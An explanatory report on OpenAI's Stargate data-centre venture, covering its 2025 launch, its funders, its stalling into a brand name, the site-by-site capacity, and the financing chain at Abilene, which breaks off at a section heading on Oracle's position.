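# The Stargate joint venture and the concentration of frontier compute

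## What was announced at the White House in January 2025?

Stargate is a programme to build data centres for OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. President Donald Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, the first full day of his second term, as a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years. The company, legally named Stargate LLC, is a joint venture of its four founding investors: OpenAI; SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor; Oracle, an American software and cloud-computing company; and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment firm.

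The joint venture went on to build little, and the name now covers more than the venture itself. By July 2025 OpenAI was using "Stargate" to mean its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included its data-centre partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave, a cloud company that was not one of the four founders.

### What a gigawatt buys

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Demand for them still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* divides the chips' use into research, training (making a new model) and inference (running a finished model for users).

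Training a language model takes so much compute because it means repeatedly adjusting a very large collection of numbers, the model's parameters, so that its next guess about the text it is fed gets slightly better. As a rule of thumb, each fragment of a word requires about six arithmetic operations per parameter. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, trained on ten trillion word fragments, would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. One H100, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a reference point, performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so it would need some 950 years. A hundred thousand H100s could in principle finish in four days, though real clusters run well below their peak speed. Inference takes much less compute per word, but the total grows with every user and every question for as long as the model is in use.

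Before Stargate, training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, according to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Kahn (2024) reported in *Is Microsoft’s $100 billion ‘Stargate’ OpenAI supercomputer AI’s ‘Star Wars’ moment?* that Microsoft had spent more than "several hundred million dollars" on the computers for GPT-4.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit speed. The world had more than 15 million H100e by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and the chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power.

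Power is the other common measure, since it limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear plant (Quartz, 2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. These figures come from a stylised model, not a real site's accounts. Epoch AI assumes that the computers alone draw one gigawatt (an "IT gigawatt"; the whole site draws more), that all the servers are Nvidia GB200s, and that a hyperscaler owns and operates the site. The hyperscalers are the largest data centre owners, namely Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

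Other estimates fall on both sides of $38 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives figures of about $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure was probably based on later, more expensive chips. Foxconn, which assembles servers, estimates up to $47 billion for Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At Bernstein's estimate of $5.9 million per server rack, including buildings and power equipment, $35 billion would pay for around 5,900 racks, which would hold more than 400,000 chips at 72 per rack.

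$500 billion buys about 13 gigawatts at Epoch AI's price and ten at the bottom of Nvidia's range. The January announcement gave no figure in gigawatts, but by September 2025 SoftBank and its partners were describing the January promise as a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment". The partners meant this capacity for a single developer, and it is close to what all the AI chips in that worldwide count needed a year after the launch.

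Most frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability) do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The owner pays tens of billions of dollars up front, much of it borrowed, and still holds the chips as they age. A developer that rents can spread its payments over time, though at this scale the owner will want a commitment to several years' rent before building anything. OpenAI later agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years, or around $60 billion a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in heise online's *OpenAI and Oracle*. Renting spares OpenAI the capital cost but leaves it dependent on another company's willingness to build, which had become a source of tension with Microsoft by 2024.

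### The first Stargate

Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive provider of data infrastructure since 2019, and the name Stargate comes from that partnership. In March 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the two companies were planning a data-centre project costing as much as $100 billion. It would include a supercomputer called Stargate, due to launch in 2028, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024).

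The report relied on three anonymous sources, one of whom had seen Microsoft's cost estimates, and mentioned "millions of specialized server chips", according to Freethink's *OpenAI and Microsoft are reportedly planning a $100B supercomputer*. Stargate was to be the fifth and largest phase in a series of supercomputers over six years. DBTA's *Microsoft and OpenAI Reportedly Working on $100 Billion Data Center Project* says that Microsoft would probably pay, and that the project would cost a hundred times as much as some of the biggest data centres then in existence. Spending on the whole plan could pass $115 billion, more than triple Microsoft's capital spending of the year before, as Deccan Herald (2024) reported from Reuters. Neither company confirmed any of this at the time, and Microsoft's spokesperson said only that it was always planning the next generation of infrastructure.

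Some reactions were scornful, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "the second worst AI investment in history", after self-driving cars. Others took the figure seriously and worried about its effect on the industry. Kahn reports the view of Jack Clark, head of policy at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, that AI was coming to need capital on the scale of mining or oil, and that such industries tend to end up with a few large firms and heavy regulation. Kahn added that a $100 billion data centre might convince a company like Amazon, whose profit margin was 8% against about 35% at Microsoft, that it could not afford to stay in the frontier business. This was a guess about a plan that existed only in a news report, but the same worry applies to the Stargate of 2025, at five times the price.

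In October 2024, Altman complained in a Reddit question-and-answer session that a lack of processing power had delayed OpenAI's products, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. Lazzaro (2025) writes that OpenAI had blamed delays on how little compute Microsoft could make available. OpenAI's exclusive arrangement with Microsoft ended when the joint venture launched. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could take new business elsewhere only after Microsoft had the chance to supply it.

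### The launch

OpenAI and SoftBank jointly wrote *Announcing The Stargate Project* (OpenAI, 2025), a statement of a few paragraphs. It describes a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over the next four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, and that will begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank is responsible for the company's finances and OpenAI for its operations. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, is chairman. The technology partners are Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI and Arm, a processor designer majority-owned by SoftBank. Oracle, Nvidia and OpenAI are to build and operate the computing system together, while OpenAI continues to increase its use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

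The statement describes an intention to invest, which is weaker than a commitment, and other phrases in it are just as tentative. The partners were still evaluating sites outside Texas and had yet to "finalize definitive agreements". On 31 January they added an update asking landowners and power suppliers for proposals and design firms for their qualifications. *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the copy on SoftBank's site, carries the standard notice that results may differ materially from forward-looking statements. Two days after the launch, the Financial Times reported that the project had no fully developed plan and that its funding was not final, according to SiliconANGLE's *New details emerge about Project Stargate as Meta discloses $60B+ AI investment* (2025).

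The speakers at the White House sounded much more certain. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) called Stargate the largest AI infrastructure project in history "by far", said the company would invest "at least" $500 billion, and expected it to create over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately". He promised to help through emergency declarations, mainly so that the data centres could get electricity. Son said the partners had signed the day before, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people) was coming "very, very soon", and that superintelligence would follow. Altman called Stargate "the most important project of this era" and predicted that AI would cure diseases at an unprecedented rate. Larry Ellison, Oracle's executive chairman, spoke mostly about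 medicine, including a personal cancer vaccine that AI could help design and make in about 48 hours.

All three executives gave Trump the credit. Son said they would not have decided to go ahead had he lost the election, and Ellison said the project would have been "simply impossible" without him. This is hard to reconcile with the timing of at least the first site, in Abilene, Texas, where work began in June 2024, five months before the election. Ellison himself said at the announcement that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were already under construction there, with room to grow to twenty. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) judged that the money would probably have been invested whoever was president, since the rush to build AI data centres was two years old. Trump also claimed that the money would normally have gone to China or other countries, which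 is even harder to reconcile with a campus already being built in Texas.

It is also unclear how much of the $500 billion was a new promise. In December 2024, Son had pledged to invest $100 billion in the United States, and Trump had urged him to make it $200 billion. Trump told reporters that Stargate was in addition to that pledge, but Axios treated the two as overlapping. Son said he had promised $100 billion, was asked for $200 billion and "came back with" $500 billion, which suggests a single pledge that grew.

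Abilene was the only project the partners could point to, and the joint venture had put no money into it. According to a Financial Times account from later in 2025, quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, the site belonged to Crusoe, a neocloud (a newer company whose main business is building or renting out AI computing capacity), and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. They had raised $15 billion in debt and equity for eight buildings, two fewer than Ellison's count. Oracle had agreed to lease the site for 15 years and was subletting it to OpenAI. Siegler adds that the site was available only because Elon Musk's company xAI had walked away from it and Microsoft had then declined to take on the lease.

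### The four funders

SoftBank stood to gain mainly through OpenAI. Axios described the venture as SoftBank doubling down on its investment in the company. In April 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI itself and tied that financing to its role in Stargate, according to TechInformed (2025). If more compute made OpenAI more valuable, SoftBank would profit as a shareholder even if the data centres themselves earned little. SoftBank's task in the joint venture was to find the money. It and OpenAI were to be the largest equity investors in the first $100 billion, and SoftBank was to raise debt to cover part of the rest.

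OpenAI's main interest in Stargate was the servers. Altman told colleagues that the venture would act as a kind of extension of OpenAI, and The Information traced the idea to his long-standing worry about access to servers. The Financial Times reported that only OpenAI would use Stargate's servers.

The launch statement names Oracle as both an investor and a technology partner, and Oracle was already OpenAI's landlord at Abilene. Any money it put into the joint venture as equity could therefore come back as revenue from a very large cloud customer. *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Oracle's shares closed 7% higher on the day of the announcement.

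MGX was the least familiar name of the four. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and G42, the region's foremost AI company, founded it in March 2024 and wanted it to eventually manage more than $100 billion. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and brother of the country's president, oversees it. The Edge Malaysia's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX helps bankroll Trump’s US$100 bil AI plan* (2025), a Bloomberg profile, describes the investment as part of Abu Dhabi's effort to move its economy away from oil. The investment may also have helped the Emirates diplomatically, because the new president favoured the project, though MGX declined to comment on its reasons. The outgoing Biden administration had just proposed limits on exports of advanced chips to countries including the Emirates, and G42's chief executive, who sits on MGX's board, publicly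 attacked those limits that same week. MGX had also backed both OpenAI and xAI, so it would do reasonably well whichever of the two came out ahead.

The launch statement does not give the size of anyone's stake. The available figures come from press reports, most of which rely on one article in The Information. Altman told colleagues on 22 January that OpenAI and SoftBank would commit $19 billion each and that OpenAI would in effect hold 40%, which implies that SoftBank would hold 40% as well. Accounts of Oracle's and MGX's contributions differ. Most give about $7 billion each, and the Bloomberg profile also has MGX alone contributing about that much, but the trade publication Data Center Dynamics interprets The Information's report as $7 billion for the pair. If they contribute $7 billion each, total equity is $52 billion and a $19 billion share is 37% of it; if they contribute $7 billion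 combined, the total is $45 billion and the share is 42%. Altman could have rounded either share to 40% when speaking to staff, so his figure does not show which account is correct.

On both readings, the four funders had promised only about half of the first $100 billion, and borrowing was to supply much of the remainder. OpenAI also did not have its promised $19 billion in cash. It had raised around $20 billion in its entire history, some of it as cloud credits, and was thought to be losing money. Data Center Dynamics concluded that OpenAI would probably have to sell shares or borrow to pay the $19 billion.

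### Musk's objection

Elon Musk made the same point more bluntly within hours. "They don't actually have the money," he wrote on X under OpenAI's post about the launch, and then added, "SoftBank has well under $10B secured. I have that on good authority." Fortune's *Elon Musk bashes Trump-backed $500 billion AI mega project* (2025) prints both posts. Musk was not a neutral observer, since he had helped found OpenAI, left it in 2018, started xAI as a competitor and was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a for-profit company. But he also had a White House office and was running the new administration's government-efficiency drive, and Data Center Dynamics remarked that it was unusual for such an official to dispute the president's flagship announcement.

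Altman first called Musk "the most inspiring entrepreneur of our time" in a post that NBC DFW quotes. He then wrote that Musk's claim about SoftBank was "wrong, as you surely know", and invited him to visit the first site, which was already under way. He added that what was good for the country was not always best for Musk's companies. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Americans should take the word of Trump and the chief executives. Trump dismissed Musk's criticism, telling a reporter, "He hates one of the people in the deal," according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk’s criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan*.

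Musk never named his source for the SoftBank figure, and nothing published that week confirms it. His broader complaint is better supported, since the Financial Times, Axios and The Information all reported that the partners still had to raise money. Altman's invitation to visit the Abilene site did not answer that complaint. Crusoe and Blue Owl were financing the buildings under construction there, so a visit would not have shown how much cash SoftBank had.

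## Did the joint venture build the data centres?

The joint venture did not build the data centres. By February 2026, thirteen months after its launch, it had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres. The Information reported this, citing three people involved, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. One campus with the Stargate name, at Abilene, is running, and at least five more are under construction. Oracle, SoftBank and several specialist developers are building them, and OpenAI gets to use them through separate contracts with individual partners.

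### How the venture stalled

The first signs came from Oracle. In March 2025 Larry Ellison told investors that the company had yet to sign any Stargate contract, though he expected a first large one "fairly soon", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oracle yet to sign Stargate contract*. Asianet Newsable reported that in June Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, said the venture wasn't formed yet, but that some of Oracle's business with OpenAI was "part of our future very much so". Son had told the White House audience in January that the partners had signed the day before. Perhaps they had signed something preliminary; the launch statement said that definitive agreements were still to come. Either way, Oracle was already selling compute to OpenAI without the joint venture.

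The Wall Street Journal reported in July that the venture had not closed a deal for any data centre. The partners had promised to deploy $100 billion "immediately". They now planned one small data centre by the end of 2025, probably in Ohio, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*. One dispute was about how many data centres to put on sites tied to SB Energy, a SoftBank company that develops energy projects and data centres. SoftBank presumably wanted the business for its own subsidiary, while OpenAI wanted capacity from whoever could deliver it soonest.

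The companies replied in a joint statement that they were "moving at hyperscale and speed" and had projects advancing in several states. Altman, appearing by video at a SoftBank event, called the relationship a "wonderful partnership" and repeated a goal of 10 gigawatts. None of this contradicted the Journal's main point, since the joint venture might not have been building any of those projects. Siegler wrote that month that Stargate "still only exists in name".

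OpenAI also tried to build its own data centres. According to The Information's reporting, as relayed by The Decoder, lenders turned it down because they would not back projects costing billions for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. OpenAI then went back to Oracle and SoftBank and dealt with each separately. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had dropped its plans to build and own data centres and had reorganised Stargate's leadership.

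OpenAI describes the same change as a choice. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said at Davos in January 2026 that the company was deliberately working with partners to protect its balance sheet. Both accounts can be true, because a company that lenders will not finance has good reason to let others own the buildings. But if The Information has the order of events right, OpenAI settled on the partners only after its first plan failed. The Information's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank declined to comment on its February report.

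OpenAI's contract with Oracle, for 4.5 gigawatts at several American sites, does not include SoftBank. Its contract with SoftBank came out of a compromise over a site in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI signed a long-term lease and kept control of the design, while SB Energy develops and owns the project. OpenAI (2026) announced the 1.2-gigawatt lease in January 2026, when it and SoftBank also invested $500 million each in SB Energy, giving OpenAI a small stake in its landlord. The division of labour at Milam resembles the one in the launch statement, with SoftBank's side responsible for the money and OpenAI for the technical side. But the shared company disappeared, along with any visible role in it for MGX, which neither builds the data centres nor owns the chips at any of the American sites.

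The venture's position has not improved since. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned it (cited in Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*). The partners do not appear to have formally dissolved Stargate LLC, but there is no sign that they have revived it. In August 2026 OpenAI signed another two-party deal, a 20-year lease on SB Energy's planned PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

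### From company to label

While the company stalled, OpenAI was using the name "Stargate" for other projects. By July 2025 these included two Texas data centres in which SoftBank had no part, the Abilene campus and a smaller site in Denton. SoftBank held the trademark, according to Bisnow. OpenAI also called the 4.5-gigawatt Oracle contract a "major milestone for Stargate". Siegler thought this was more than a branding exercise, because the partners had been setting up a real joint venture with a great deal of money in it, and their agreements might eventually become an issue.

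If SoftBank had objected to OpenAI's broad definition of Stargate, it had stopped by 23 September, when it joined OpenAI and Oracle in a statement that adopted the definition and called Stargate OpenAI's "overarching" platform (SoftBank, 2025). The partners announced five new sites and showed reporters around Abilene, an event that Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) presented as an answer to critics. The partners said that the new sites, Abilene and OpenAI's projects with CoreWeave together came to nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and over $400 billion of investment over three years. They expected to secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025, "ahead of schedule".

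The new definition made the promise much easier to keep. In January the partners had said that a new company intended to invest $500 billion. In September they counted any contract for capacity, regardless of who signed it or paid. The capacity total is also unclear. The partners said that Oracle's three new sites and a possible 600-megawatt expansion at Abilene could deliver over 5.5 gigawatts, and that two SoftBank sites could reach 1.5. Those figures already add up to 7 gigawatts without the existing Abilene campus or anything from CoreWeave, so the 5.5 probably included Abilene.

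By April 2026 OpenAI no longer described Stargate as a company. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls it OpenAI's "long-term effort to build the compute foundation" for AGI. The Financial Times quoted OpenAI calling it an "umbrella for our compute strategy", and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) called it a "catchall brand". OpenAI's post argued that financing and partnership structures may change and that capacity coming online is what matters. That is true for training a model, since a chip works the same whether Oracle or the joint venture owns it, but it is less true for whoever borrowed the money to buy the chip, because the financing structure affects them directly.

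The old description is still in use. The OECD's *The Stargate Project* (2026), an entry added to its database of AI policies in late April, still describes SoftBank as having financial responsibility and Son as chairman, then lists sites that Oracle is developing. A reader of that entry alone would conclude that the company announced at the White House was building them.

### The American sites

The sites' capacity has to be counted carefully, because companies usually announce what a campus will have when it is finished, and some quote whole-site power while others quote IT power. Whole-site power is 20–50% higher, mostly because of cooling, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. Vantage, the developer of the Shackelford County campus in Texas, gives the campus's IT power as 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI converts this to about 2 gigawatts for the whole site, because Texas summers are hot and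 the campus uses cooling that saves water but is less efficient.

Epoch AI makes its estimates from satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for, because a large data centre needs enormous chillers that are hard to hide. An image can show that the chillers are in place but not whether the computers are on.

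The whole-site figures for the first seven sites below come from Epoch AI's survey *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), and the IT figures come from its later pages on each site. The last two rows use the developers' announced figures. Epoch AI last updated its data on most of the unfinished sites between May and July 2026, and on Lordstown in April.

| Site | Developer | Chip owner | Planned, whole site | Planned, IT power | Status | Full capacity expected |
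|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW | 824 MW | Operating: 618 MW delivered by September 2026, 824 MW estimated in November | Late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | 1,400 MW | Under construction | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW | 1,750 MW | Under construction | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | 857 MW | Under construction | End of 2028 |
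| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | 988 MW | Under construction | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | 902 MW | Under construction | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW | – | Land partly cleared | Unknown |
| Georgia | – | – | 3.2 GW | – | Announced July 2026 | – |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | SB Energy | – | 10 GW | – | Announced August 2026 | 2032 (first 800 MW in 2028) |

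Shackelford County will probably be the next site to open. It is about 20 kilometres from Abilene and will have ten buildings. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* estimated that the first building would be fully working in August 2027. It took the construction date in a Texas state filing and added six months for installation and testing. Oracle is more optimistic, and said on 20 November that the handover of racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips was "on track for the coming weeks". At Abilene about three months passed between the first racks and a working building. At the same pace, Shackelford would have one in early 2027. The full campus would hold 3.6 million H100e, more than three times as many as Abilene.

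The New Mexico campus, also known as Project Jupiter, is the largest of those under construction and has had trouble with its power supply. It is to run on up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, which before the AI boom usually powered commercial sites that needed only a few megawatts. In March 2026 the state's Land Office blocked a natural gas pipeline to the site, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, a June analysis by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data-centre projects. Environmental groups were also asking federal regulators to slow the permits, which could delay the project by years. Satellite images from June showed structural work on the main buildings but no finished roofs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* puts completion at the end of 2028, a year later than the date in the site's stormwater permit.

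SoftBank's two original sites are running well behind schedule. In September 2025 the partners said that Milam County and Lordstown could together reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months, by March 2027. By March 2026 the first building at Milam had steel framing and part of a roof, and filings gave October as its delivery date. In *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, Epoch AI expects the whole campus to be finished at the end of 2028, partly because comparable projects have taken a median of two to two and a half years to get from land clearing to one gigawatt.

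Lordstown is further behind. SoftBank said it had broken ground there and would have a data centre operating in 2026, but a satellite image from late February showed some cleared land and no large-scale data-centre construction. The site is mainly a factory where SoftBank and Foxconn make AI servers and data-centre equipment, and the town has banned future data centres. If this was the small Ohio data centre the partners had planned to finish by the end of 2025, the joint venture missed even its reduced target.

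The two Midwestern campuses are at an earlier stage than Shackelford. At Port Washington, two buildings were about half roofed in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*. Babu reported for Reuters that Vantage is to invest over $15 billion there, while Epoch AI puts the cost of the finished campus at $34.2 billion. Most of the difference is probably the chips, which Oracle will own. In Saline Township, groundwork for the first of three buildings had begun by March, despite local opposition. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* bases its end-of-2028 date on the local utility's deadline for supplying full power, which is December 2027 with a possible one-year extension.

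The Georgia campus is too new for satellite images to show much. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion on a new mega 3.2 GW data*, gives a cost of $30 billion for 3.2 gigawatts, or about $9.4 billion per gigawatt. That is a quarter of Epoch AI's price for a complete data centre but close to the $9–11 billion that Cleanview gives for a building with power but no chips. The $30 billion therefore probably excludes the chips, which are the most expensive part.

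### Abilene

Abilene was first planned as a cryptocurrency mining site. Land clearing for the first two AI buildings began around the end of May 2024, and Crusoe started building them that September, with thousands of people working around the clock. A year later, Crusoe announced that the first phase was live. This was the fastest construction Cleanview had measured anywhere. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, however, dates the second building's completion to late December. In the satellite image from 26 September 2025, building 1 looks finished, with cars parked neatly beside it, but there are still trucks and construction equipment around building 2.

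Part of the speed came from building a power plant on the site. New data centres in some parts of the United States wait years for a grid connection, up to seven in northern Virginia. Crusoe applied for a permit for a 360-megawatt gas plant five months before the White House launch and got it six days later. It chose turbines derived from aircraft engines because the larger type that utilities use had waiting times of up to seven years. Oracle has described the plant as a backup to the grid. The approach was expensive. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, about double the usual price. That figure includes the gas plants but not the chips.

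The later buildings took longer. Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of faults in power and cooling equipment, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites. Buildings 3 and 4 were due in March 2026 and looked complete from above that month, and Epoch AI at first counted them as working. Then Oracle posted on 22 April that 200 megawatts were operational, enough for only two buildings, and Epoch AI halved its estimate of the site's working capacity. It now thinks buildings 3 and 4 started up in late May, though Cleanview wrote in June that they were not yet online.

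On 10 September Clay Magouyrk, Oracle's chief executive, said that six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of IT power, had been delivered to the customer. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were working by 1 November. It reasons that building 8 looked in March the way building 3 had looked the previous September, and that building 3 took another seven months to start working. But on 20 November Oracle still called the campus "nearly complete". The 618 megawatts are well supported, and 1 November is a reasonable guess for the full 824, though it may be a few weeks early.

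With all eight buildings running, Abilene has about 400,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or a little over a million H100e. Epoch AI ranks it second in the world by compute, behind SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Training the hypothetical trillion-parameter model from the previous section would take the whole campus a little over eight hours at peak speed.

OpenAI has used the Abilene site for its main models. It wrote in April 2026, when only two buildings with about 255,000 H100 equivalents were working, that it had trained GPT-5.5 there. Oracle says OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra at the site, though its statement calls the model "Astra-6". The campus, which Trump and Ellison presented at the joint venture's launch, has therefore produced the kind of model they promised, whatever became of the venture itself.

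The campus will not grow further for OpenAI. The September 2025 statement had counted a possible 600-megawatt expansion next to the campus, but Oracle and OpenAI dropped it in March 2026 after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Meta then considered leasing the space from Crusoe. Nvidia helped bring the two together, presumably because it hoped to sell chips to whichever company moved in.

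Microsoft took the space instead. On 27 March Crusoe announced that it would build two more buildings for Microsoft and a 900-megawatt power plant beside them (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). That brings the two neighbouring projects to ten buildings and 2.1 gigawatts. Microsoft's project is probably the same expansion that OpenAI gave up, though the 900 megawatts may look bigger because it is measured differently. At Abilene's ratio of whole-site to IT power, it corresponds to about 620 megawatts for the computers. Microsoft, which had passed up the original site, still owns about 27% of OpenAI.

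Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, said the company had considered expanding Abilene further but "chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". Bloomberg's mention of financing suggests that this choice was partly constrained. But OpenAI later signed larger leases elsewhere, so the episode is poor evidence that it wanted less compute. It better shows that "planned capacity" can change quickly, since 600 megawatts that the partners had included in their September plans went to another company within six months.

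### How much of the promise exists

How much of the promised $500 billion and 10 gigawatts exists depends on what counts. The costs below are Epoch AI's estimates for finished sites, including chips.

| What counts | Capacity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Built by the joint venture | None | None reported |
| Delivered at Abilene, per Oracle | 0.6 GW of IT power | $23 billion |
| Working at Abilene, per Epoch AI | 0.8 GW of IT power (1.2 GW whole site) | $31 billion |
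| Working or under construction at six sites | 6.7 GW of IT power (9.3 GW whole site) | $255 billion |
| Under contract in April 2026, per OpenAI | Over 10 GW | – |
| Everything in the list of sites | Over 22 GW, mostly whole site | – |

OpenAI prefers to measure progress by contracts signed. In April 2026 it wrote that it had committed in January 2025 to securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029 and had "already surpassed that milestone". The 10-gigawatt figure dates from after the launch, but the 2029 deadline matches the four-year period in the launch statement. The partners had also set an earlier deadline of the end of 2025, which OpenAI missed. The Information reported that OpenAI fell short of its goal of 10 gigawatts from Oracle and SoftBank by then and turned to Amazon, Google and the chipmakers AMD and Cerebras for more capacity.

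OpenAI's own numbers support this. In April, it said it had added more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days. If its total was then only just above 10 gigawatts, it had about 7 at the end of January. But OpenAI's *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025) had already claimed over 8 gigawatts of planned capacity in October, so "planned" capacity evidently included some that OpenAI had not yet secured.

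The investment is harder to measure. In October 2025 OpenAI put the investment behind those 8 gigawatts at more than $450 billion, or about $56 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's estimates for the six sites are equivalent to $38 billion per IT gigawatt. Nvidia's higher prices could explain the gap. Rent could also explain it, because the September statement valued the Oracle partnership at over $300 billion, and Oracle's rent has to cover running costs and profit as well as construction. The six sites would use about half of the $500 billion on Epoch AI's figures, and two-thirds to four-fifths at Nvidia's $50–60 billion per gigawatt.

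By November 2026, nearly halfway through the four-year plan, Stargate had switched on computers amounting to about 8% of the planned 10 gigawatts, or 12% counting whole-site power. These figures somewhat understate the builders' progress because they exclude money already spent on unfinished campuses, and they leave out the capacity that OpenAI rents from CoreWeave. Large campuses also open late in their construction and then fill quickly. Even so, the five unfinished sites would have to add 5.9 gigawatts of IT power by the end of 2028. That is about 2.7 gigawatts a year, four times the rate at which Abilene grew after its first building opened.

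## Who pays, and who loses if OpenAI cannot?

Other companies borrow to build Stargate's data centres, and OpenAI is supposed to pay them back through rent. If it couldn't, the company that rents to it directly would usually bear the first loss. That company is Oracle at Abilene and at four of the campuses under construction, and SoftBank's SB Energy at Milam County. At PORTS-Pike, the planned Ohio campus, Nvidia could bear much of the loss because it has promised up to $105 billion so that SB Energy can find lenders.

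### The chain of contracts at Abilene

A typical Stargate site depends on three agreements. A developer borrows money to build the shell, which is the building with power and cooling but no computers. A cloud company leases the shell for many years and buys and installs the chips. OpenAI then rents the computing from the cloud company.

Each party relies on its customer's contract to raise money. The bank lends to the developer because the cloud company has signed a lease, and investors fund the cloud company's chips because OpenAI has agreed to rent them. This kind of customer commitment is called an offtake agreement, and without one a developer would struggle to borrow billions for an empty building.

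The developer at Abilene is a partnership of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, a data-centre investment firm. The partners started with $3.4 billion for the first two buildings in October 2024 and added $11.6 billion for the other six in May 2025, bringing the total to the $15 billion mentioned earlier. The Financial Times reported that month how the money was divided.

| Party | What it put in | What it relies on |
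|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $9.6 billion, in two loans | Oracle's rent, with the buildings behind it |
| Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital | About $5 billion of their own money | Whatever Oracle's rent leaves after the loan payments |
| Oracle | A 15-year lease, and about $40 billion for chips | OpenAI's payments |
| OpenAI | Payments for computing | Its customers and investors |

The figure for chips looks high. At Bernstein's price per rack, Abilene's 400,000 chips and the buildings that house them would together cost about $33 billion, so Oracle may have paid closer to $20 billion for the hardware. Either way, Oracle has more money in the site than anyone else.

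If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent on the buildings for the rest of the 15 years, and it would own several hundred thousand ageing chips with no customer. The developers would lose nothing as long as Oracle kept paying. If Oracle stopped too, the developers would take the first losses, up to their $5 billion. JPMorgan would lose money only if the buildings sold for less than the unpaid part of its $9.6 billion in loans. For that to happen, the sale price would have to be more than a third below what the buildings cost.

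So JPMorgan is exposed mainly to Oracle and only indirectly to OpenAI. This explains how lenders could refuse to finance data centres that OpenAI would own, yet finance ones it would use.

### Oracle's position

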